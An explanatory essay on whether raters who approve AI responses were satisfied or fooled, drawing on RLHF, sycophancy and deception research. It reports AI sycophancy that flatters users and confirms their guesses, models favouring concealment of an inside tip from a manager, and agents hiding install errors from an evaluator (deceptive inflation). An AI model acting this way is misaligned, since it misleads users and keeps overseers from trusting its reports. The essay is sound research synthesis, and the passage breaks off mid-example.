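# The informed-endorsement test: did an approved AI response satisfy the rater or fool them?

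## Why a rater's approval can mean two different things

To train and evaluate AI assistants, companies rely heavily on people's opinions of the assistants' answers. A person may approve a response because it gives them what they want, or because they lack a fact that would have changed their verdict. Under the informed-endorsement test, a response fooled the person only if they would withdraw their approval on learning the relevant facts. The criterion has no settled name, and most studies that apply it never state it.

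A rater is anyone whose judgement of an AI response is recorded, whether a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user. Approval is any favourable judgement, such as a "correct" label, a high score, a preference over another response, or a decision to act on the response's advice.

### From ratings to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use people's approval to shape a model's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for a language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. In the last step,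 an algorithm adjusted the language model until its responses scored well on the reward model, which replaced the contractors' ratings on prompts that no person had rated.

A reward model in the common Bradley–Terry form gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

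If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. If raters pick $y$ three times out of four, training pushes the difference in reward towards $\ln 3$, about 1.1. The formula includes the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, but not the reason for that choice.

Raters also differ in how much they check. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic describe how they collected hh-rlhf, a dataset that later studies often use. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the "more helpful and honest" of two responses at each turn. The researchers mostly left the meaning of "helpful" to the workers' intuitions. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred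 responses containing web links that did not work. Workers and researchers agreed on which response was better only about 63% of the time.

### Sycophancy and honest error

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what accuracy or good advice supports. Researchers disagree about whether it has to involve a falsehood. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false belief the user has signalled. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a loss of independent judgement rather than a factual error, and adds that warmth or agreement alone does not qualify. The broader definition is more useful for praise, which can mislead without any false statement of fact.

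An honest error is a false or poor response from a model that has no tendency to favour such responses because they mislead. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar line when they set aside "competency failures", which occur even if the user has signalled no view. A model that gives everyone the wrong year for a treaty has made an honest error, while one that gives the right year until the user suggests another is sycophantic. A rater who does not know the date may approve either response, so learning that the rater was mistaken does not by itself show what kind of model produced the answer.

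### Three approvals of one weak essay

Suppose three students have written an essay together. Its argument is circular, and their teacher would fail it. They ask an assistant for feedback, and it replies that the essay is persuasive and ready to hand in. Each student, on a separate screen, gives the reply a thumbs-up.

Ruth wanted to know whether the essay was good, and she believes the praise. Tomas knows the essay is weak, but it is late and he wanted some encouragement, which he got. Ines has no fixed standard. She approved the reply because it read pleasantly, and she might have chosen differently on another evening or if the question on the screen had been worded differently.

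The log shows identical approvals from Ruth, Tomas and Ines. If they learned the teacher's verdict a minute later, Ruth would withdraw her approval and Tomas would keep his. We can't tell what Ines would do.

The assistant's behavior in this story is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on poems, mathematical solutions and arguments. The researchers had generated the arguments to contain logical errors. The assistants gave more positive feedback on the same text when the user said they had written it or really liked it.

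Ines is realistic too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In that research, people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out to them. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing rating data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also point out that "helpful" means informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, which is roughly the difference between Ruth and Tomas.

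Asking every rater the same question twice would probably show that Ines answers inconsistently, but it wouldn't separate Ruth from Tomas, who would both press thumbs-up again. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that repetition alone also cannot detect annotators who read a word differently but consistently. Separating Ruth from Tomas requires giving them new information between the first answer and the second.

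### The 2023 evidence and its two readings

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human ratings encourage sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fit a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those comparisons. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs held out for testing, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

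Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of a response's approval. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of approval by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that probability, and in some variants of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted choices better than matching the user did.

For a second experiment, the same researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Crowdworkers saw a user state the misconception and chose between a response that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a sycophantic response that agreed. Each sycophantic response was the one that a preference model scored highest among 4,096 sampled candidates. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction,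 but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model that was used to train Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher than the explained correction on 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

In hh-rlhf the raters wrote the user's side of the conversation themselves, so a response that matched the user's beliefs will often have matched the rater's. A rater who holds a false belief and takes agreement as a sign of accuracy is in Ruth's position, while one who simply enjoys agreement is in Tomas's. Both raise the regression coefficient by the same amount, so it can't show whether a rater was fooled or just liked being agreed with. The truthfulness feature can't show this either, because it reflects GPT-4's opinion of what was true, and nobody recorded the rater's.

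The misconception experiment provides some evidence that raters approved false responses out of ignorance. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the flattery was not aimed at them, and they could not look anything up. The trend with difficulty also suggests ignorance, since a pure taste for agreement should not depend on how hard a falsehood is to spot. But raters who like a supportive tone and reject only blatant falsehoods would produce the same trend. Sharma and colleagues recorded which response each rater preferred, but did not then show raters the correct answer and ask whether their preference had changed.

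Shapira and colleagues draw the same distinction. Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they do share it. They conjecture that shared belief would make the bias strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses. That would be worth testing, but a stronger bias in that case would fit either explanation, because the person who wrote the prompt is both the most likely to share its mistake and the most pleased by agreement.

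### How the finding has held up

Later work has mostly confirmed the direction of the 2023 result, but in a narrower set of cases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf and two other collections of human choices, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena lets visitors to a public site vote between two models' responses, and Community Alignment gathers choices from annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

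| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

A tie was the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the remaining gap comes from cases where the user was right, and a rater who prefers agreement with a correct claim isn't making a mistake. Some of what Sharma and colleagues measured may have been this kind of warranted agreement, although their regression included truthfulness as a separate feature. Only the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is worrying.

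The raters with the most personal instructions show the smallest gap. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, annotators had to follow their individual opinion and ignore what "the company or others might value". If people privately wanted flattery and hid it behind official criteria, we would expect these raters to show the largest gap. However, the datasets also differ in their mix of claims and in the responses available to raters, so the wording of the instructions may not be the cause.

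The evidence on personal advice is similarly mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice. It found that the preferred responses were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

The claim that preference training makes models sycophantic, which many authors took the 2023 paper to show, has held up less well. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training, on three benchmarks of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had already found that their own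 model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. They added that training with a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but training with theirs did not.

Ratings can affect sycophancy even where they did not cause it. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses earned the higher average reward. Selecting the top-scoring response out of many increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

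All of this work uses previously recorded choices, or reward models trained on such choices. A grader can establish that a user's claim was false, but not whether the Chatbot Arena voter knew it was. The 23.4-point gap may come from voters who sincerely thought they had behaved well, voters who wanted somebody on their side, or both. The same uncertainty applies to experiments such as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), whose participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality.

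### What better-informed raters would fix

Ruth approves of the response because she lacks information. She would change her rating if she had time to check, a teacher's opinion, or a second AI system that pointed out the circular argument. Sharma and colleagues call for methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings", and their proposal would help raters like her.

Expert assistance would not change Tomas's rating, because he already knows what the teacher would tell him. His thumbs-up would still train the reward model to favor praise for weak essays. To change that, the developer has to ask him a different question, such as whether the feedback was accurate rather than whether he liked it, or give less weight to his liking it. Or the developer may decide that a person who knowingly wants encouragement should get it, and look for a way to give it to Tomas without also giving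 it to Ruth. Fact-checking can't settle that decision, because it is about what the assistant is for.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI said "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Those clicks came from users in Ruth's position and users in Tomas's, in unknown proportions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may well help with users who enjoy flattery at first and later regret it. But a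 user like Ruth who never hears the teacher's verdict will stay satisfied, however late her satisfaction is measured.

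## The test stated exactly, and what it cannot tell

Write $a(r, I) = 1$ if a rater with information $I$ approves response $r$, and $a(r, I) = 0$ if they do not. Let $F$ be the relevant facts, meaning truths that the rater lacked when approving and that bear on the standard by which they were judging. The response fooled the rater only if

$$a(r, I) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad a(r, I + F) = 0,$$

with the rater's standard the same in both verdicts. In words: they approved the response, and by the same standard they would have disapproved of it had they known the facts.

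Ideally, we would compare two copies of the same rater at the same moment, only one of whom knows $F$. Since that is impossible, a study has to collect a first rating, tell the rater $F$ (disclosure), and ask for a second rating. A change from approval to disapproval after disclosure is a withdrawal, and the withdrawal rate is the fraction of initial approvals that are withdrawn. Raters also change their answers out of inattention or second thoughts, so some withdrawals have nothing to do with $F$.

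For Ruth, $F$ includes the fact that the essay is weak, but for Tomas it doesn't, because he already knew that. So if he changes his rating after hearing the teacher's verdict, it can't be because he learned something about the essay.

### Scores and comparisons

If raters give scores $s(r, I)$ instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the test measures the drop, $s(r, I) - s(r, I+F)$. A rater who goes from 9 out of 10 to 3 has changed their mind more than one who goes from 9 to 7, who may still be fairly pleased. The drop carries more information than a yes or no, but someone has to decide how large a drop counts as a withdrawal. A study that counts every drop will report more fooled raters than one that requires the score to fall below the midpoint.

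In a paired comparison, a reversed preference corresponds to a withdrawal. The rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with information $I$, and $y'$ to $y$ with $I + F$. This version of the test is harder to interpret. The rater may reverse because the rejected response was better than it looked, with no change in their opinion of the one they chose. They may also fail to reverse when both responses misled them. If Ruth chooses the warmer of two replies that both praise the essay, the teacher's verdict will lower her opinion of both, but she may still prefer the warmer one. Comparisons between two bad responses can therefore miss misled raters whom the test would have detected if they had given a simple thumbs-up.

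### Four pairs of verdicts

To cover all the combinations, suppose two classmates also rate feedback on the essay. Sana sees the same praise as Ruth and Tomas, thinks the essay's argument is circular, and gives the praise a thumbs-down. Viktor sees a different reply, which points out that the argument is circular. He thinks the essay is fine and gives the criticism a thumbs-down. Then all four hear the teacher's verdict.

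| First verdict | Second verdict | Student | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Disapproves | Ruth | The praise may have fooled her |
| Approves | Approves | Tomas | The praise did not fool him |
| Disapproves | Disapproves | Sana | She rejected the praise and was right to |
| Disapproves | Approves | Viktor | He rejected accurate criticism |

Ines, who had no fixed standard, could end up in either of the first two rows whatever the teacher thinks of the essay.

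Raters can keep their approval for different reasons. Tomas keeps his because he wanted encouragement. Someone who has checked a proof line by line will keep theirs, and so will someone who could not follow the proof but guessed correctly that it was valid. None of them was fooled, but the guesser's first rating was poor evidence that the proof was valid.

The withdrawal rate uses only the first two rows. A study that follows up only approved responses will miss Viktor's case, even though training on his thumbs-down would make a model less likely to give accurate criticism.

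### What a valid application needs

The facts have to be true, the rater has to believe and understand them, and the standard has to stay the same. Any of these conditions can fail without the failure showing in the recorded verdicts.

If someone wrongly tells Ruth that her teacher would fail an essay that deserves a good mark, she may withdraw her approval of accurate praise. A true but lopsided disclosure can have the same effect, as when an experimenter reads out the teacher's one harsh remark and omits the compliments. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for language model outputs that are technically true but mislead through framing or selective emphasis, and the experimenter's disclosure misleads in the same way.

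If Ruth thinks the teacher has a grudge against her, she may keep her thumbs-up after hearing the verdict. She has heard $F$ but doesn't believe it, so her second rating isn't informed. The same is true of a rater who is shown a correct proof that the answer was wrong but can't follow it. In the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, the AI researcher Scott Emmons told Daniel Filan that a person's "belief" depends both on how much evidence they have and on how good they are at interpreting it. Disclosure adds evidence but not necessarily the skill to interpret it. Raters who don't believe or understand a disclosure make the withdrawal rate too low, and false disclosures can make it too high.

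The standard is the easiest of the three to change by accident. Suppose the teacher stands beside Tomas while he rates the reply a second time. Tomas is embarrassed, judges it by its accuracy this time, and gives it a thumbs-down. With a subscript for the standard, the test compares $a_s(r, I)$ with $a_s(r, I+F)$, but here we compared $a_s(r, I)$ with $a_t(r, I+F)$. Tomas withdrew his approval although nobody fooled him. A study can cause the same problem by asking "How helpful was this?" the first time and "How accurate was this?" the second.

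Some cases are hard to classify even in principle. Suppose Tomas learns that the essay counts for half his final grade, and says he would have wanted frank criticism had he known. If his original standard was "cheer me up", his standard has changed. If it was "give me whatever suits my situation tonight", the essay's weight is a relevant fact and the praise failed by his own standard. His two ratings are the same in both cases. Asking raters to write down what they want before they first rate a response would help, although they may not know their own standards well enough to do so.

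### Why withdrawal is necessary but not sufficient

If a rater would have given the same approval knowing the facts, their approval did not depend on ignorance. So a rater was fooled into approving only if they would withdraw their approval on learning the facts. They can still be misled about a detail without withdrawing it. A rater may believe a wrong date in an otherwise excellent history of a war, learn of the mistake, and still approve the answer. On a ten-point scale, the same rater might take off a point.

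However, a rater can withdraw approval without having been fooled. Suppose Nadia asks the assistant to format a bibliography, which it does correctly, and she approves. She then learns that the essay is going to fail and, out of annoyance, gives everything the assistant did a thumbs-down. She withdrew her approval after learning a true fact, but nobody had fooled her about the bibliography. We could exclude her case because the essay's mark is irrelevant to the formatting, or because she has stopped judging by her original standard. Either reason would be correct, but we need to know why she changed her rating to apply it, and we can't learn that from the two ratings alone.

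A rater's false belief can also come from somewhere other than the response. Suppose a friend had told Ruth the essay was excellent, and the assistant only wished her luck with handing it in. She approves, hears the teacher's verdict, and withdraws her approval because a warning would have been more useful. Shi and colleagues define deception to include outputs that maintain a false belief as well as those that create one, which seems right for sycophancy, where the user often already holds the false belief. But we could say the good wishes maintained Ruth's belief only if we had some reason to think a more neutral reply would have left her less sure.

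So a sufficient condition would also require that the rater withdraws approval because they learn from the facts that the response fell short of their standard, and that the response created or sustained their mistake. Asking raters for their reasons gives some evidence about the first requirement. To test the second, a study could give other raters a neutral response and see whether they make the same mistake.

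### A mistaken rater and a deceptive model

Even when a rater withdraws approval for the right reason, we learn only that the approval was a mistake. In the treaty example, raters would withdraw approval from both the honestly mistaken model and the sycophantic one once they saw the right year.

Shi and colleagues describe a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce something plausible. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The rater reads the same sentence in all three cases, so we should expect each of the rater's two verdicts to be the same across them.

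Researchers disagree about which of these cases to call deception. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Shi and colleagues do not require the pursuit of an outcome, so they count a model that habitually invents citations as deceptive even if it has no objective in doing so. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) has the narrowest definition, requiring a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

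A survey also called *AI Deception*, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines deception without requiring intent but excludes ordinary hallucination. Its definition has three conditions: the receiver's action must actually or potentially benefit the model, the action must be reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief must conflict with the model's own. The receiver's belief doesn't have to be false. If a model has the wrong year stored for the treaty but gives the correct one, it could deceive a rater into believing the truth, and the rater would still approve after learning the correct year. Deception under this definition therefore doesn't always lead a rater to withdraw approval, and a rater may withdraw approval over an honest error that involved no deception.

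Shi and colleagues want evidence of three things before they call a response strategic deception rather than a by-product of training. The model must have an objective, represent misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and have selected the response on that basis. Researchers can look for this evidence by changing the incentives, reading the model's written reasoning, checking whether its actions match its stated intentions, or examining its internal representations.

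The experiment most like disclosure varies what the recipient knows and measures the effect on the model. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play a trading system that had acted on an inside tip. A manager asked whether the system had received non-public information. The prompt stated either that she already knew about the tip or that she would know only what was in the model's report. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured concealment before it produced an answer. When the manager did not know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did.

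That is evidence that the possibility of misleading her affected the models' preferences. No number of withdrawals by the manager could have provided such evidence. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions, and only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. Shkolnikov also does not conclude that the models had a deceptive aim of their own, since such an aim could have come from the prompt or the training data.

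In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) would also separate strategic deception from habit by whether the behaviour responds to what the other party believes. One of their examples is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Most current sycophancy is probably closer to habit, as Shi and colleagues also think.

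Another approach is to find out what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that their benchmark elicits a model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. This is an improvement, but a model can contradict its stated belief without lying. Smith and colleagues found that several Google models, when asked, described most of the benchmark's scenarios as implausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one scenario with stage directions, as if it were writing fiction.

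For the treaty, a developer can run a much simpler check by asking the model for the year without suggesting one. If the model answers correctly, and gives the wrong year only after the user proposes it, the wrong answer was not an honest error. This establishes sycophancy, which is often all a developer needs to know, but not an aim to mislead.

### When the rater sees only the log

The nearest formal relative of the informed-endorsement test comes from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They ask what RLHF teaches a model if the person judging it sees only part of what happened. Each course of events $\vec{s}$ has a true value $G(\vec{s})$, according to the evaluator's own reward function. The evaluator sees a log, forms a belief about which events could have produced it, and judges by the average value under that belief, $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})$. When observations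 are deterministic, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. The evaluator can err in either direction:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\, G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big).$$

The first is the overestimation error and the second is the underestimation error. If the rater were told the whole truth about what happened, $E^+$ would be the drop in their score. The reward function never changes, which corresponds to the condition that the rater's standard stays fixed.

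In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. It can attempt this normally, so that a failure leaves an error message in the log. It can also attempt it with an instruction that discards error messages, or stop after the drivers. An evaluator who finds nothing about CUDA in the log doesn't know whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. The table gives the values when the evaluator attaches a penalty of 1 to hiding an error. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

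| What happened after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Agent stopped | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

An evaluator who thinks a silent log is 50% likely to hide a failure values it at $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 1 = -2$. They value a visible failure at −4, so they tend to prefer the hidden one. If we tell them what happened, the hidden failure's value drops to −5 and their preference reverses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the evaluator chooses the hidden failure about 88% of the time before disclosure and 27% after it.

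Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that always discards errors appears to the evaluator to earn $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$ on average, but it actually earns 3. An agent that leaves errors visible earns 3.5 on both counts. RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best policy, the apparent value is higher, and the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. In this setting, the incentive to hide errors disappears if the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five sixths.

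However, more suspicion isn't always better. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and that the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. The best policy is now to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so RLHF selects that policy. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, because otherwise the evaluator would suspect it of hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where a policy lowers the average underestimation error (here from 5.4 to 0) but has less true value than the best policy. Emmons, one of the paper's authors, compares it to a child who carries a broom through the living room so that his parents can see he is cleaning.

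The evaluator undervalues what the agent that stopped did, just as Viktor undervalued the criticism he rejected. Disclosure would raise the agent's score from −4.4 to 1.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover the ground. Suppose the log is completely determined by what happened, and compare a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select with a policy that RLHF selects and that is not truly optimal. The selected policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value, and a bar for an average error. Then

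$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the selected one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

They also tried correcting for the evaluator's ignorance without giving the evaluator more information. In simulations of four settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version given an exact description of what the evaluator would believe found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the learned policy still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so how much the evaluator valued each kind of installation could not be inferred from the ratings. In practice, nobody has an exact description of a rater's beliefs, although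 later work such as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues to develop this approach.

Despite its name, deceptive inflation does not require intent. Emmons told Filan that the authors deliberately left the agent's mental processes out of the definition. He gave the example of a robot that innocently opens a refrigerator door and leads a very confused person to conclude that it has cleaned the house. His response to such cases is that training would not favour opening the door unless doing so earned more approval. He thinks the definition makes most sense for behaviour produced by such training.

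Rating studies can make a similar comparison. Suppose raters approve 50 of a model's 100 responses before a round of training and withdraw 10 of those approvals after disclosure. After training, they approve 70 and withdraw 28. The withdrawal rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, and although total approvals rose by 20, the number remaining after disclosure rose by only 2. This result would be much better evidence than any single withdrawal that training had rewarded misleading responses, but it would not be evidence that the model aimed to mislead. The comparison would also depart from Lang and colleagues' definition, which compares a policy with the truly optimal one, not with an earlier version of itself. Emmons said they considered allowing other reference points but decided against it because the choice could change the definition's meaning so much.

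## Which facts the rater has to learn

The definition of the informed-endorsement test represents all the relevant facts with one symbol, $F$. But a study has to choose which facts to disclose, and the same rater may withdraw approval after learning one fact but not another.

### Four kinds of fact

Facts about the subject concern whatever the response described, for example that the essay's argument is circular or that the treaty dates from a different year. Facts about consequences concern what happened when somebody relied on the response, for example that a shopper bought the recommended camera and it lacked the feature they needed. Facts about the source's aim concern what the system was trying or instructed to do, such as promote that brand of camera. Facts about selection concern why the rater saw this response and not another, for example that the assistant would have praised any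 essay or that it showed only the examples that fitted the rater's theory.

The table gives one disclosure of each kind about the praise for the weak essay, with the reactions we might expect.

| Kind of fact | What the student learns | Ruth, who wanted an assessment | Tomas, who wanted encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The argument is circular | Withdraws approval | Keeps it |
| Consequences | A substitute teacher marked the essay in a hurry and passed it | Probably keeps it | Keeps it |
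| Aim | The operator told the assistant to keep students cheerful so that they renew their subscriptions | Probably withdraws it | Depends on whether he needs encouragement to be sincere |
| Selection | The assistant praises every essay | Withdraws it | Keeps it, unless he wanted praise meant for him |

Ruth still approves of the response after the lucky mark because the assistant told her the essay was ready to hand in, and the mark seems to confirm that. But the essay's argument is still circular. In studies that ask for a second rating once the outcome is known, this kind of luck can make a bad response look good or a good one look bad.

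Selection facts behave more strangely. Suppose the essay had been excellent and the same assistant had praised it. Before asking, Ruth thought there was a 60% chance that it was good, and she assumed that an assistant would praise 90% of good essays and 30% of bad ones. After the praise, she should be

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 82\%$$

confident. If she then learns that the assistant praises everything, she should go back to 60%, because she would have read the same words whatever she had written. She may well withdraw her approval of a reply that was perfectly true. She wasn't fooled about the essay, but she was fooled about how much the praise was worth. So a study that reports a withdrawal should also report which kind of fact produced it.

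Revealing the system's aim and asking the rater again isn't a substitute for telling the rater how the system chose its response. The two are easy to confuse because a system meant to sell something usually selects what it says accordingly. But an assistant instructed to promote a camera may recommend it to someone for whom it really is the best choice, and a model can praise every essay without being told to, because training rewarded praise.

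### Misled by valid examples

An experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, isolates selection unusually well. They recruited 557 people online to play a guessing game with the chatbot GPT-5.1-Chat. Each player saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. The chatbot then gave another sequence, and the player guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The game adapts a 1960 task by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people typically settled on too narrow a rule and tested it with sequences that fitted it.

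Batista and Griffiths gave the chatbot one of five sets of instructions. Of the 557 players, 504 gave a final guess.

| Condition | How the chatbot chose or presented sequences | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Took them from a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Obeyed the true rule but broke the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Validated the player enthusiastically, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
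| Rule confirming | Obeyed the true rule and fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the game, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

Average confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and by 5.4 with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones. Players who saw confirming sequences and never found the rule became 10.5 points more confident.

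The effect on confidence is much clearer than the effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences was not statistically significant ($p = 0.143$). The difference between the default chatbot and random sequences was significant ($p < 0.001$), but that comparison was exploratory. Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as equivalent, but for discovery they allowed a margin of 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than either chatbot's discovery rate. In the random condition, 16.1% of players gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition, though this probably doesn't explain a 66-point difference in the average change in confidence. A five-minute number game also has lower stakes than most things people ask chatbots about.

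Players did not need to reason badly to be misled. Suppose a player has seen data $d_0$ and states a hypothesis $h^*$, drawn from their beliefs $p(h \mid d_0)$. A sycophantic chatbot draws the next example $d_1$ from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the examples we would expect if the player were right. The player takes $d_1$ for an independent sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over hypotheses and examples,

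$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

A population of such players gets no closer to the truth, even as each player keeps seeing examples that fit $h^*$ and becomes more confident in it.

All the players in the confirming condition would have to learn that the chatbot chose each sequence because it fitted their guess. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the sequences, since 8-10-12 does obey the rule. Telling players the true rule, which is a fact about the subject, would correct those who guessed wrongly, but a player who had correctly guessed "even numbers" would still think the chatbot had properly tested the guess. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", it would also help to learn that 2-8-14 obeys the rule and that the chatbot had been avoiding sequences like it.

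The default condition needs a different disclosure. Nobody had instructed that chatbot to agree, so telling players that it was trying to confirm their guesses could well be false. Telling them that its examples tended to fit their guesses would probably be true, since the results were so similar to those from the chatbot that was instructed to agree. Batista and Griffiths measured players' confidence in their guesses, not their approval of the chatbot, and report no second rating after a disclosure. The experiment therefore shows that players were misled, but not that they would withdraw their approval once they learned how.

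A general warning about sycophancy discloses less than it seems to. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe and discusses the day's news with a chatbot. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each day has two headlines, and each headline has a 60% chance of being reassuring if vaccines are safe and a 40% chance if they are dangerous. One version of the chatbot reports only true headlines, but when it responds sycophantically, it picks the one that best supports what the user has just said.

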